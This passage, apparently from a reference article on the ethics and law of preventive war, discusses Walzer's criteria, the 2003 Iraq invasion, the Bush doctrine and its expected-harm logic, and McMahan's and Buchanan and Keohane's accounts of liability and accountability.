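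The evidence about deterrence also raises a problem for Walzer. If Israel fought because Egypt's success would have left it weaker, the war starts to look like the balance-of-power wars he condemns. He replies that leaving Nasser's army in place would have exposed Israel to attack at any time, which is worse than a shift in power that might become dangerous one day. The first danger is more serious, but the difference is one of degree.

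### Can so vague a test restrain anyone?

Kurtulus calls Walzer's line "a nightmare scenario" for anyone who cares about international stability. A frightened government can usually persuade itself that its enemy means harm and that waiting is dangerous. Walzer himself says the phrase "sufficient threat" is "necessarily vague". He refuses to say how close the attack must be or how long a state must try diplomacy, because the answers vary from case to case. Israel's reliance on reservists limited how long it could negotiate, but a country with a large standing army could not use that reason to cut diplomacy short.

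Walzer replied in 1977 that political leaders already make these judgements, and that the rest of us do not condemn all of them. Citizens and other governments look at what the enemy did and decide whether the response was reasonable. In his 2004 talk he added that any moral language can be misused. For example, undemocratic governments have called themselves democracies, and the remedy was to explain why they were not.

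This is a good answer to someone who wants to abandon moral argument about war, but it does not show that Walzer's test is safer than Webster's, which at least requires a government to name the attack it expects.

The test still rules out a good deal, because it depends on things everyone can see, such as an army in the desert, rather than on speculation about a rival's ambitions. The American planners who suggested provoking a war with the Soviet Union in 1954 could not have met Walzer's conditions, because they were responding to an arms race.

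### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq fails Walzer's test, though it does worse on some parts than others. Saddam Hussein was openly hostile to the United States, but hostile speeches do not count as intent to attack. Iraq was not gathering forces against anyone. The Bush administration could have relied on Walzer's exception for arms programmes that break an agreed limit, since Resolution 687 had set one in 1991 and Iraq would have been in breach if it had kept the weapons. Even then, the invasion would have struggled to meet the third condition, because no one had shown that a few more months of inspections would greatly increase the danger.

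Walzer opposed the war before it began, even while assuming that much of the American intelligence was right. In *No Strikes*, published in The New Republic in September 2002, he accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to develop nuclear ones. He still called the proposed war preventive, because nobody expected an Iraqi attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday". He added that if officials truly believed Iraq was on the verge of having a nuclear bomb, their months of threatening war without fighting it looked like criminal negligence. His argument never depended on the weapons being absent, so the discovery that they did not exist left it unchanged.

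Walzer's position depended on inspections, and he wanted the inspectors to return with "visible and overwhelming force" behind them. If Iraq kept them out or obstructed them, and America's allies still refused to act, he expected that he and many others would "very reluctantly" support the war. Iraq let the inspectors in two months later. If it had refused, Walzer might have supported an invasion to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

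Walzer was also more willing to use force against Iraq than his opposition to the invasion suggests. At a debate that autumn, recorded in Pew Research Center's *Iraq and Just War*, he said that "a just and necessary war" could have been fought in the 1990s, when Iraq began to block the inspectors. He compared Iraq to a prisoner on parole because it had lost part of its sovereignty by invading Kuwait, and the UN could enforce the conditions. Another panelist, the political theorist William Galston, agreed that Iraq had broken its obligations but argued that only the Security Council could enforce them. He said that individual citizens do not acquire the right to enforce a law when their government fails to do so. Walzer thought that this left the law without any enforcement, because the Council was unwilling to act.

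A war of enforcement in the late 1990s might also have led to a search that found nothing, since the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

### Force short of war

Walzer's alternative to the invasion was to continue containing Iraq. Writing in The New York Review of Books in February 2003, he defended three measures and was frank about what each one cost:

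- The embargo kept out weapons and military technology, but it also contributed to malnutrition among children and left hospitals without supplies. Walzer wanted to let in more civilian goods, and blamed Saddam for spending Iraq's money on other things.
- In the no-fly zones, which covered about half of Iraq, American aircraft stopped the Iraqi air force from attacking Kurds and Shia Muslims. This required bombing radar and anti-aircraft sites about twice a week.
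- The inspections would have to go on indefinitely, with troops nearby. Walzer thought they would be useful even if the inspectors found nothing, because Iraq could not easily deploy weapons while inspectors were moving around the country.

He admitted, with some embarrassment, that the inspectors were in Iraq only because of the American threat of war that he had opposed.

Supporters of the invasion argued that a short war would be kinder than permanent sanctions and bombing. Walzer answered "Well, maybe", and asked who could guarantee that the war would be short. In the 2006 preface to his book he went further, arguing that governments are not morally allowed to be optimistic about a war when other people will bear the risk. He also rejected the French position that force must always be a last resort, arguing that there is always something else to try. When the invasion began, Walzer's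 *So, is this a just war?* (2003) called it unjust because lesser measures could have met the threat. He thought Saddam's side was unjust too, and hoped for a quick American victory.

In the preface, Walzer calls for a separate theory of force short of war that would be more permissive than the rules for war. Governments could use such force preventively against a brutal regime that had attacked others or massacred its own people and seemed likely to do so again. Walzer says his objections to preventive war do not apply here, because limited force does not have war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences".

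That answers only part of Walzer's own case against preventive war. He had also objected that it kills people who have done nothing threatening, and the Iraqi civilians who suffered under the embargo had done nothing threatening either. Walzer does say that no one may impose a blockade that deprives civilians of food and medicine. Applied strictly, that rule would condemn much of what happened to Iraq in the 1990s.

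Walzer was least certain about nuclear weapons. In The New Republic he wrote that weapons of mass destruction and fast delivery systems had "perhaps" narrowed the gap between preemption and prevention until there was little strategic or moral difference. He discussed Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, which people sometimes defend on these grounds. Iraq was formally at war with Israel, and once the reactor was running, Israel could not have bombed it without endangering civilians. Walzer did not say outright that the raid was just, and he denied that the United States had a similar case in 2002.

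The example is awkward for his theory because a state that builds a reactor is not preparing for war in the way Egypt was in May 1967, so his second condition would normally exclude it. If the last chance to stop a weapon can make up for the lack of visible preparation, the second condition provides much less protection.

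## The Bush doctrine's case for acting before a threat is imminent

Webster and Walzer both assumed that a dangerous enemy would prepare visibly, for example by massing troops. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that its worst enemies would not. If terrorists could spread a biological agent from an ordinary crop duster, a government that waited for visible preparations might see none before the attack.

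### The argument of 2002

Bush made the case on 1 June 2002 to graduating cadets at West Point. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007) reprints much of the speech. Bush said that enemies had once needed great armies and industries to endanger America, but that the attacks of 11 September had cost less than a single tank, and that with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a weak state or a small group could do far more damage.

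He then argued that Cold War defences would not stop them. Deterrence works by threatening retaliation, which means little to a terrorist network with no country or citizens to protect. Containment fails if a dictator can put such weapons on a missile or pass them secretly to terrorists. Treaties fail because tyrants sign and then break them. Bush concluded that waiting for threats to "fully materialize" would mean acting too late.

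The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, chapter V of the National Security Strategy published that September, made the argument official policy. It added that "rogue states", meaning brutal governments that break treaties, sponsor terrorism and seek WMD, were harder to deter than the Soviet Union had been. It argued that Soviet leaders were cautious and treated nuclear weapons as a last resort, while rogue rulers took more risks and could use the weapons to frighten the United States out of defending their neighbours. On that reasoning, which does not depend on terrorists, an Iraq with a nuclear bomb in 1990 might have kept Kuwait.

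The chapter says that lawyers had usually judged whether a threat was imminent by looking for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. It argues that governments had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" because enemies who expected to lose a conventional war would choose weapons that they could hide and use without warning. The greater the threat, it argues, the stronger the case for acting early. It also says that the United States had long kept the option of striking first at "a sufficient threat", a phrase that Walzer uses too, but it leaves out his conditions.

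The strategy did set limits. The United States would not use force against every emerging threat, would try to agree with its allies on which threats were worst, and, when it acted, would always aim to eliminate a specific threat. Much of the chapter is about export controls, missile defence and helping countries secure dangerous materials.

The argument is hard to dispute when applied to known terrorist groups. Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) criticised the doctrine in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* but accepted that preventive attacks on such groups were relatively uncontroversial. A group's past attacks and public statements make up for the lack of evidence about its next plot. The argument is harder to extend to states, because a state has territory to lose and its rulers usually want to survive.

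The ideas also predated the 11 September attacks, which officials cited to justify them. Keller and Mitchell, in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, trace them to a 1992 Pentagon draft, a 1998 letter to President Clinton and a 2000 think-tank report, among other documents. Several of these were by people who later joined the administration. On the afternoon of the attacks, an aide recorded that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's instinct was to hit Saddam Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden. Four days later, Bush turned down proposals to attack Iraq. This history is a reason to doubt that the new argument persuaded these officials to want a war, but it does not show that the argument was wrong.

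### The doctrine's legal defenders

Abraham Sofaer, who was the State Department's legal adviser under President Reagan, wanted lawyers to ask whether force was necessary rather than whether an attack was imminent. An essay from the Hoover Institution applies to Iraq the four factors he used: how large the threat is, how likely it is to materialize if nobody acts, whether alternatives have run out, and whether force would serve the purposes of the UN Charter.

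Sofaer's own record shows how far the Bush doctrine moved from earlier American positions. In 1989, while still legal adviser, he wrote that there was no evidence Iraq had been planning an attack that could justify Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak. According to Foreign Policy Blogs' *Preventive Military Action* (2010), he later accepted that preventive force without the Security Council's approval was illegal, but argued that it could still be legitimate. This position is more candid, and it gives up the claim that the law already allowed such force.

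The Justice Department's *Authority of the President to Use Military Force Against Iraq*, an opinion of 23 October 2002, held that the timing of an attack mattered less than it had in Webster's day. It said the president should also consider how probable an attack was, whether it would become more probable, whether diplomacy was practical and how much harm the attack would do. The probability needed to justify force would fall as the possible harm rose.

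In the opinion, the lawyers applied this to Iraq and said the president could find a high probability that Saddam would use WMD again, since he had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. But they added that force might be justified even if the probability of an Iraqi attack, or of Iraq arming terrorists, "were relatively low". They admitted having no information on whether force was necessary at a particular time to exploit a closing window of opportunity. This was a serious gap, because their test relied on such a window to explain why a government could not wait.

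The opinion's precedents are also weaker than they look. It cites American strikes on Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, and the 1989 invasion of Panama. Each followed an attack on Americans or, in Iraq's case, an attempt to assassinate former President George H. W. Bush. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* points out that striking an enemy who has already attacked is much less controversial than striking one who has not.

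The Cuban missile crisis is a closer parallel, but the American government chose not to justify its blockade as self-defence. According to Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, this was because if threatening deployments counted as armed attacks, each government would decide for itself when to use force, and others could not even criticise the decision intelligently (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq*, 2003).

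Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak is the closest case, and the Security Council condemned it with American support. The Justice Department replied that the United States had objected only to Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, and that Iraq had become more dangerous since then. But the department conceded that nuclear weapons had not completely removed the requirement that a threat be close in time.

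John Yoo, who worked in the office that issued the opinion, developed the approach in a 2004 article, *Using Force*. He argued that governments should compare the expected harm of an attack with the harm and expense of preventing it. The Harvard lawyer Alan Dershowitz, in his 2006 book *Preemption*, was more interested in creating rules than in defending this war. He argued that governments already act on predictions, so they should decide openly how many mistaken interventions to accept to avoid missing a real attack.

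### The expected-harm rule

The doctrine contains a simple decision rule: act when the probability of an attack, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of acting. If *p* is the probability, *H* the number of people the attack would kill and *C* the number the war would kill, the rule permits war when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose an attack would kill one million people and a war to prevent it would kill 100,000. If the probability of the attack is above 10 per cent, waiting leads to more expected deaths than the war. At 15 per cent, waiting leads to 150,000 expected deaths, so the war appears to save 50,000 lives on average.

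The official documents did not state the rule in numbers. The Justice Department's lawyers treated force as proportionate if it was limited to what was needed to remove the threat, which they said might include removing Saddam from power. They left out half of the rule by not comparing the deaths a war would cause with the deaths it might prevent.

Even the full rule compares war only with doing nothing. Suppose that inspections and sanctions would cause 5,000 deaths and reduce the risk of attack from 15 to 3 per cent. The expected toll would be 5,000 plus 30,000, or 35,000 deaths, about a third of the war's toll. War may also fail to remove all of the risk. If it reduced the risk only from 15 to 5 per cent, it would cause 100,000 actual deaths to prevent 100,000 expected ones.

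The rule also depends on the estimate of *p*. Uncertainty alone need not distort the decision, since a government that thinks 5 per cent and 25 per cent equally likely can use the average, 15 per cent. But a government watching twenty hostile states will overestimate some of the dangers and underestimate others, and if it follows the rule, it will tend to go to war where it has overestimated them. If each state posed only a 2 per cent risk, a war against the one that seemed to pose a 15 per cent risk would kill 100,000 people to prevent 20,000 expected deaths. The estimate of Iraq's weapons was too high, which favoured war.

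A war may also make other wars more likely by encouraging other states to claim the same right. If it raised by one percentage point the chance of another war that would kill two million people, that would add 20,000 expected deaths to its toll, and the threshold in the example would rise from 10 per cent to 12 per cent. Nobody could measure this effect so precisely, but leaving it out treats it as zero.

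A defender of the doctrine can add all of these considerations to the calculation. Sofaer's factors already include the alternatives, and Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said in October 2002 that other remedies should come first. As Steinberg and colleagues report, she also said that the risks of waiting "must far outweigh" the risks of acting. If "far outweigh" means three to one, the threshold in the example becomes 30 per cent. These corrections make the rule much more reasonable, but the prospect of a terrible weapon is then no longer enough by itself to justify war.

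Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly favoured a much lower threshold. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty" in its response.

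As a rule for starting wars, this would be far more permissive than the expected-harm rule. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill one million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, a tenth of the toll of the war in the example. The attack would have to kill more than ten million people before a 1 per cent chance could justify that war. But Cheney was talking about a particular plot, and the first response was to send the head of the CIA to Pakistan, which a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is enough to justify.

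### Was it only a new name for preventive war?

Critics who called the doctrine preventive could point to Rumsfeld, who Keller and Mitchell note used "preventive" and "preemptive" almost interchangeably. *Preemptive War and International Law*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, reads the strategy more charitably, as applying the old imminence rule to new weapons.

That reading fits the passages about hidden weapons and surprise attacks. It fits less well with the aim of stopping rogue states "before they are able to threaten or use" WMD, because a state that cannot yet threaten anyone is not about to attack. Bush himself was less careful to preserve the old rule. In his January 2003 State of the Union speech, he criticised those who "have said we must not act until the threat is imminent", as quoted in *The Dangers of Preemption* (2003), a San Francisco Chronicle opinion piece published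 days before the invasion.

The critics are right that the Bush administration used the word "preemptive" for what was actually preventive war. The older law on preemption therefore doesn't support the administration's case, but this doesn't show that preventive war is always wrong.

### Were deterrence and containment failing?

Condoleezza Rice had made one of the best arguments against the doctrine. In early 2000, she wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that there was no need to panic about rogue states, because if they acquired WMD, they would be unable to use them without bringing "national obliteration".

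Steinberg and colleagues thought the record supported this view. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 after the United States failed to make its commitment clear, but once it had done so, he did not attack another American ally in the region. North Korea may have had one or two nuclear bombs for ten years and had not attacked anyone. They concluded that Saddam was difficult but not impossible to deter.

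The best reply is that deterrence had worked against an Iraq without nuclear weapons. With a bomb, Saddam might have attacked the Kurds or seized oil fields near Kuwait, expecting the United States would not dare overthrow him. Steinberg and colleagues accepted this and thought there was a good case for preventing him from developing WMD, especially nuclear weapons.

But this argument is about nuclear weapons, while much of the public case concerned WMD in general. Keller and Mitchell argue that the single label allowed officials to use evidence of possible chemical weapons alongside images of mushroom clouds. A stock of mustard gas would not have protected Saddam from invasion as a nuclear bomb might. Inspectors could also look for an Iraqi bomb, and by early 2003 they were in Iraq doing so.

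### Would Saddam have armed terrorists?

The administration's most alarming scenario was Iraq secretly giving weapons to al-Qaeda. Steinberg and colleagues could not rule it out, but thought it very unlikely. Saddam would have risked his survival for a group he could not control and whose aims he did not share. After 11 September he also had to assume that the United States might trace the weapons back to him.

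The Justice Department answered that after a transfer it would be very hard to learn where and when terrorists would use the weapons. A government would therefore have to act before the transfer, and because the harm could be so great, even a low probability might be enough to justify acting. But this reply relies on the expected-harm rule, so it requires an estimate of the probability and of how the war would change it.

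War could have increased the danger. Steinberg and colleagues warned that an attempt to overthrow a government might provoke it to use its weapons. Deterrence depends on the ruler having something to lose, and a ruler facing removal by an invading army may have no reason to hold back. Steinberg and colleagues also complained that the strategy did not distinguish between destroying weapons and overthrowing governments. Announcing the doctrine gave its likely targets another reason to hide any weapons they had.

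### The legal grounds for the invasion

The governments that invaded Iraq based their main legal case on three Security Council resolutions rather than on the doctrine. Resolution 678 had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area, Resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms, and Resolution 1441 found Iraq in breach of them. The governments argued that the ceasefire had suspended the authority to use force without ending it, and that a serious enough breach revived it.

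On the day the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, the Justice Department (2002) advised the White House that the resolution did not alter the authority to use force under earlier resolutions. On that view, the United States already had permission. The British government, however, needed Resolution 1441 to revive that authority.

Peter Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003 that there was "a reasonable case" that Resolution 1441 had revived the authority to use force without another vote. He warned that a court might well disagree, and said the safest course would be a further resolution. He also rejected the American doctrine where it claimed a right to use force beyond a proportionate response to an imminent attack, because international law recognised no such right. Ten days later he told Parliament in a short public answer that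 the resolutions authorised force, and left out his doubts. The full advice stayed secret until 2005.

A Dutch inquiry later rejected the argument from the resolutions. The Netherlands had supported the invasion politically but not militarily, and in 2009 its government asked Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, to lead an investigation. His committee reported in January 2010 that the invasion had no sound mandate in international law, and that nobody could reasonably read Resolution 1441 as allowing individual states to use force to make Iraq comply. The finding did not bind any court, but it carries some weight because it contradicted the position of the committee's own government.

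The United States still appealed in part to self-defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush claimed a right to act under Article 51 because of the "nature and type of threat posed by Iraq". Just Security, however, states that the United States conspicuously declined to invoke self-defence. In its letter to the Security Council of 20 March 2003, the United States said that existing resolutions authorised the invasion. It also described the action as necessary to defend itself, but made no separate case under Article 51, which helps to explain the disagreement.

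Even the State Department's lawyers did not defend the doctrine in its broadest form. Two of them, Taft and Buchwald, wrote in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law* (2003) that a state may not strike another merely because the other might someday be able and willing to attack it.

The Iraq War is a poor legal precedent for preventive self-defence. Customary international law changes when states act on a claim of legal right and other states come to accept it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Illegal?* (2003) conceded that the invasion was formally illegal but suggested that such an act could change the law. Illegal acts can do so, but the invading governments mostly claimed to be enforcing existing Security Council resolutions, and many other governments rejected even that claim. At most, the invasion is a precedent for the claim that a few states may revive an old Council authorisation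 without asking the Council again.

Iraq matters much more as a political precedent than as a legal one. Few people outside foreign ministries followed the argument about Resolution 678, but far more people heard Bush say that waiting was too dangerous. A government that wants to strike early can make the same case, whatever the lawyers wrote in 2003.

### What later American strategies kept

Bush's second National Security Strategy, in March 2006, kept the doctrine even though nobody had found the weapons in Iraq. It repeated that the United States would, if necessary, act before it knew the time and place of an attack, though it added a preference for non-military action. National security adviser Stephen Hadley, who had helped revise the 2002 text, said the doctrine "remains sound".

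President Obama's 2010 strategy dropped the language of preemption. It promised to exhaust other options before war whenever possible, and to weigh the risks of acting against those of waiting. In 2016 his administration adopted Bethlehem's factors for judging imminence. The American law professor Jack Goldsmith argued that this was virtually the Bush doctrine under another name. Just Security disagreed, because no Obama official had claimed a right to attack an enemy that had never attacked and probably never would. It acknowledged that American and British statements about Islamic State implied a right to strike the group before it had planned an attack on either country. But by then Islamic State had attacked several other countries and killed American and British citizens.

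President Trump's strategy of December 2025 declared a "predisposition to non-interventionism" and called for a high bar for intervention. Less than three months later the United States went to war with Iran and called the war preemptive.

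## The view that preventive war is permissible in principle but rarely in practice

Under the expected-harm rule, every death counts the same, whether the person killed was plotting an attack or was a conscript who knew nothing about it. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, argues that the difference between these two people largely decides whether a preventive war is just. He thinks such a war can be just if the people it kills have done something to lose their protection against being killed. But governments can hardly ever show this, so he opposes almost every preventive war likely to be proposed.

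### All defence is against future harm

All defence is preventive in the sense that it aims to stop harm that has not yet happened. Someone who fights off an attacker halfway through a beating is trying to prevent the remaining blows. The fact that an attack lies in the future therefore cannot by itself rule out using force against it.

An attack that has begun is usually better evidence of coming harm than a threat to attack next year. But the harm is still not certain, since the attacker may be incompetent, lose his nerve or suddenly fall ill. McMahan uses an imaginary example, the Paralysis Case, to argue that a more distant attack can be the more likely one.

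In about a week, an illness will leave you completely paralysed for a time. An old enemy finds out and tells you that he will kill you while you cannot move. You overhear him explaining the plan to an accomplice. You also find his diary, where he has worked out the details and written that the prospect of being caught only encourages him. You go to the police, but he used to be a psychiatrist and persuades them that you are delusional. You cannot hide, because only one hospital can keep you alive, and you cannot get a bodyguard.

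McMahan thinks that you may kill the would-be attacker now, before the attack is imminent. The details of the case remove the usual reasons for waiting. Under the law, people who fear an attack should normally go to the police, but here the police have failed. Waiting also gives a would-be attacker time to change his mind, but a man who has already raised a knife could change his mind too.

The problem also arises in real cases. Courts have rejected pleas of self-defence from women who killed their violent husbands while the men slept, even when the court accepted that the woman reasonably believed her life would soon be in danger. The law required these women to wait for an attack that they might not have been able to resist.

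Many people would apply the same reasoning to states and accept a preventive war if there were compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, if force would work much better now than later, and if peaceful means had failed or were bound to fail. But these conditions all concern the threatened state's situation and leave out what the people it would attack have done.

### Liability and the Future Killer Case

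A person is liable to be harmed when, because of something he has done, harming him does not wrong him. He can be liable without deserving to suffer. If he is trying to kill someone, for example, his victim does not wrong him by using the force necessary to stop him.

McMahan compares preventive war with imprisonment. Suppose prison's only purpose were to protect the public from future crimes. Most people would still want a court to convict someone before locking him up, even if a medical test predicted crimes more reliably than a past conviction does. The conviction must therefore matter for some reason besides its value as evidence of future crimes.

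In the Future Killer Case, scientists have found a rare combination of genes that makes a person more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer, regardless of treatment. A five-year-old boy with these genes torments animals and is fascinated by murderers, but he has committed no crime. May society lock him up for life?

Some people will reluctantly accept locking up the boy if nothing milder would protect others. McMahan thinks they may be right, but he regards this as quarantine rather than punishment. A health authority can confine someone with a deadly infection without supposing he has done anything wrong. The need to protect other people outweighs his right to be free, but he still has that right. Locking up the boy would therefore wrong him, even if it was the best thing to do. Society would owe him compensation that it does not owe a convicted murderer, and might have to go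 to great lengths to give him a normal and happy life.

Quarantine must also be proportionate. Killing the boy would be wrong if confinement would work, even if killing him were slightly more reliable. McMahan accepts that killing him might be proportionate if nothing else could stop him.

A preventive war against people who are not liable would need the same kind of justification as the quarantine. It would be harder to justify because many of the soldiers it killed would never have taken part in the attack it was meant to prevent, and no one can compensate the dead. It would have to avert a very great disaster.

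The traditional view, which Walzer shares, is that a preventive war has no legitimate targets, because the other side's soldiers are not yet threatening anyone. McMahan instead bases liability to be attacked on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, and a person can bear that responsibility well before he attacks.

### How someone can become liable before attacking

The clearest case is a person who has already committed a related offence. McMahan imagines a husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave in two days for a year's military service abroad. He has a history of extreme violence when jealous, he is drunk, and he has convinced himself that she will be unfaithful while he is away. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him. But holding her captive makes him liable, because it makes it easier for him to kill her and is evidence that he might. Killing him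 in his sleep would be proportionate to the captivity and the danger to her life together. If his only offence were cheating on his taxes, he would not be liable, because that offence has nothing to do with the danger.

Iraq would have fitted this pattern if it had held a formidable stock of WMD in 2003. Keeping the weapons would have broken the 1991 ceasefire terms and made a future attack possible. McMahan doubts that the breach alone could have made war necessary or proportionate, but he thinks it might have given the countries endangered by the weapons a right of preventive defence. He adds that there was no good reason to believe the weapons existed.

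He concedes less here than it may seem. If Iraq had had the weapons, it would have done something to make itself liable to attack, but war would still have had to be necessary. The right to wage it would also have belonged to the countries in danger, and it is easier to see how Iraqi weapons would have endangered Kuwait than how they would have endangered the United States.

McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle’s Tanner Lectures*, finds in Grotius an older version of the idea that an offence can make preventive force permissible. Grotius thought it unjust to use force solely to forestall a distant danger, but he held that once a state has begun a wrongful war, those fighting back may also disarm it. This would justify making Iraq give up its weapons in 1991, after it had invaded Kuwait. McMahan defended a similar view in an article on the Gulf War but later came to doubt it.

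Planning an attack can also make someone liable. The enemy in the Paralysis Case has not attacked anyone, but he has started to carry out a plan to commit murder. The law similarly treats conspiracy as a crime. The equivalent between states would be a secret plan for a surprise attack that the victim could not resist later. McMahan's nearest real example is Israel's raid on Osirak, although he admits Israel had no reason to fear an attack at any particular time. A reactor is also much weaker evidence of a plan than the diary.

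McMahan extends liability furthest in a second version of the Paralysis Case, where your enemy has decided to kill you but has made no plans. He tells you this because he wants you to know that he has won, and you are certain that he is not bluffing. McMahan thinks he is already liable, because his decision has greatly increased the chance that you will be murdered and he is responsible for that increase. His announcement only gives you evidence of the decision.

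This is unorthodox, since criminal law does not punish intention alone and just war theory normally requires an act. But it explains why the man differs from the boy in the Future Killer Case. The boy is dangerous because of his genes, while the man has made a choice. Someone might object that the man could still change his mind, but so could the man with the diary, and in both versions you will be helpless by the time you find out whether he has.

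### Why the justification rarely succeeds

In these examples the victim knows far more than anyone usually does. McMahan imagines an "intentionometer", a device that detects people's intentions without error and measures their strength. He says prevention would have a profoundly different moral and legal status if such a device existed. Without it, the evidence that someone intends to attack is almost always too weak to justify prevention.

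A state's actions are even harder to predict than those of the man who wrote the diary, because a government contains many powerful people who want different things and answer to different institutions. Even a secret war plan may be one that nobody expects to use. McMahan suggests checking how many of the predictions about states in last year's newspapers came true.

Governments are also poor judges of their own case. McMahan notes that the Bush administration's argument relied mainly on Iraq's supposed WMD, its recent aggressive wars and its hostile speeches about the United States. Critics replied that the United States also had such weapons, had fought such wars and was threatening Iraq. American officials would have answered that their threats were not unjust, but most people believe that about their own country's threats. In a later chapter, *The conditions of liability to preventive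 attack*, McMahan says that perhaps the most compelling objection to preventive war is that almost any aggressor could use the idea as a pretext.

### Soldiers who know nothing of the plan

Even perfect intelligence about a country's leaders would not settle whether its soldiers are liable to attack. In an example McMahan calls the Unmobilized Military, a country's political leaders are secretly preparing to start an unjust war in a year's time. Diplomacy would fail, and waiting would make defence much harder. The leaders have made themselves liable to attack, but their soldiers are on their bases, doing ordinary peacetime training, and don't know that anyone is planning a war.

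A preventive war would be fought mostly against these soldiers. Killing the leaders instead is seldom practical, and it might convince their successors that their country really was under attack. So the attacker needs some reason to think that the soldiers are liable too. McMahan rejects several:

- The state as a whole might be liable, including its army. But civilians also belong to the state, so this would make them targets too.
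- The soldiers are armed and in uniform. But an American who walked onto a Swedish base today and killed a soldier there would be committing murder.
- The soldiers will attack later. But in a long war with universal conscription, so will pupils now in their last years of high school, and that does not make it right to kill them now.

It is also not enough that the soldiers would obey an unjust order. McMahan points out that nearly all soldiers would. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most people will harm someone if an apparent authority tells them to.

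The best answer McMahan can find is that two facts together make the soldiers liable even though they have done nothing wrong, which lawyers call strict liability. The soldiers chose to join the army, or at least let it conscript them, and so committed themselves to fight when ordered. They also had the bad luck to serve leaders who are now preparing an unjust war.

On this view, a woman who joins the army of a peaceful democracy for admirable reasons could become a legitimate target overnight because of a cabinet decision she knows nothing about. A man who joins an aggressive dictator's army expecting unjust orders is not liable to attack if the dictator has quietly given up his plans. McMahan accepts both of these uncomfortable results but admits that his solution is not fully satisfactory.

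It fits conscripts badly, because someone forced into the army almost at gunpoint has hardly made the kind of choice that could forfeit his protection. Chatterjee's *Introduction* to a collection on preventive war reports that McMahan later drew an awkward conclusion from this, that a country that conscripted everybody and brutally punished refusal might be immune from preventive attack, while a country with a volunteer army would not be.

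If the attack is a year away, many others will have left the army by then, and they share no responsibility for a war they will not fight. A few more have privately resolved to refuse an unjust order. A preventive attacker cannot identify these people, so it knows that some of those it deliberately kills will be innocent. McMahan softens this by saying that these soldiers have given other countries reason to expect them to fight, and so may have no justified complaint. That is hard to accept in the case of a conscript who is about to leave the army.

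Liability also comes in degrees. McMahan argues that volunteers in an aggressive dictatorship's army are more responsible for the threat than volunteers in a peaceful democracy's army, because they had more reason to expect unjust orders. A threat barely serious enough to justify attacking the dictatorship's soldiers would therefore not justify attacking the democracy's. Conscripts who know nothing of the plan are the least responsible, so the case for killing them must be stronger still.

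Applied to Iraq, this gives a mixed answer at first, because its soldiers served a dictatorship that had invaded two neighbours, but many of them were conscripts. But his two-part test also requires that the leaders were actually preparing an unjust war, and nobody has shown that Iraq's were. If they were not, the soldiers were not liable, whatever Washington believed. A preventive war against a threat that did not exist therefore wastes lives and money, and it also kills people who never lost their protection from attack.

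McMahan concludes that a preventive war nearly always involves deliberately killing people who are innocent or only slightly liable. It could be justified only if the consequences of not fighting would be disastrous for everyone taken together, including the people on the other side. He thinks a government could meet this burden, but very rarely.

### Buchanan and Keohane's penalties for being wrong

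If bad evidence is a large part of the problem, better institutions might help. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to hold governments responsible for what they say about distant threats. They wanted rules that would protect the basic human rights of people in every country, including the one under attack.

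Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, explains that they found the existing system of Security Council approval both too strict and too lax. A single veto can block a justified war, but nobody has to answer for a bad decision. Under their scheme, force would be available only against someone who was wrongfully planning sudden and massive violations of human rights. It would work like this:

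1. A government that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. If the Council approves, the government uses force.
4. The reviewers examine whether its claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate. They also examine the claims of the states that opposed it.
5. The side that was wrong pays a penalty.

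If the war turned out to be unjustified, the states that fought it might have to pay compensation, and they would lose much of their say over any territory they occupied. Banta reports that if it was justified, the states that stayed out might have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.

The penalties are meant to make exaggerating a threat expensive. Suppose a government privately expects a war to be worth $20 billion to it, and would forfeit $50 billion if the reviewers found no real threat. If it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the threat is real, its expected penalty is 70 per cent of $50 billion, or $35 billion, which is more than the war is worth to it. If it is 90 per cent sure, its expected penalty is only $5 billion, so it still expects to gain from the war. Other governments can therefore learn something from its willingness to accept the terms. A state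 that believes the evidence but wants to protect an ally faces a similar risk if it objects.

This works better against dishonesty than against honest mistakes. If American officials were 90 per cent sure about Iraq's weapons, the penalty in the example would not have stopped them, but it would have given them a good reason to let the inspectors finish, because a few more months of inspections would have cost far less than $50 billion. But leaders may be out of office by the time a review is complete, and their country's taxpayers would pay the penalty. Reviewers can also search for weapons more easily than they can establish whether a ruler would have used them.

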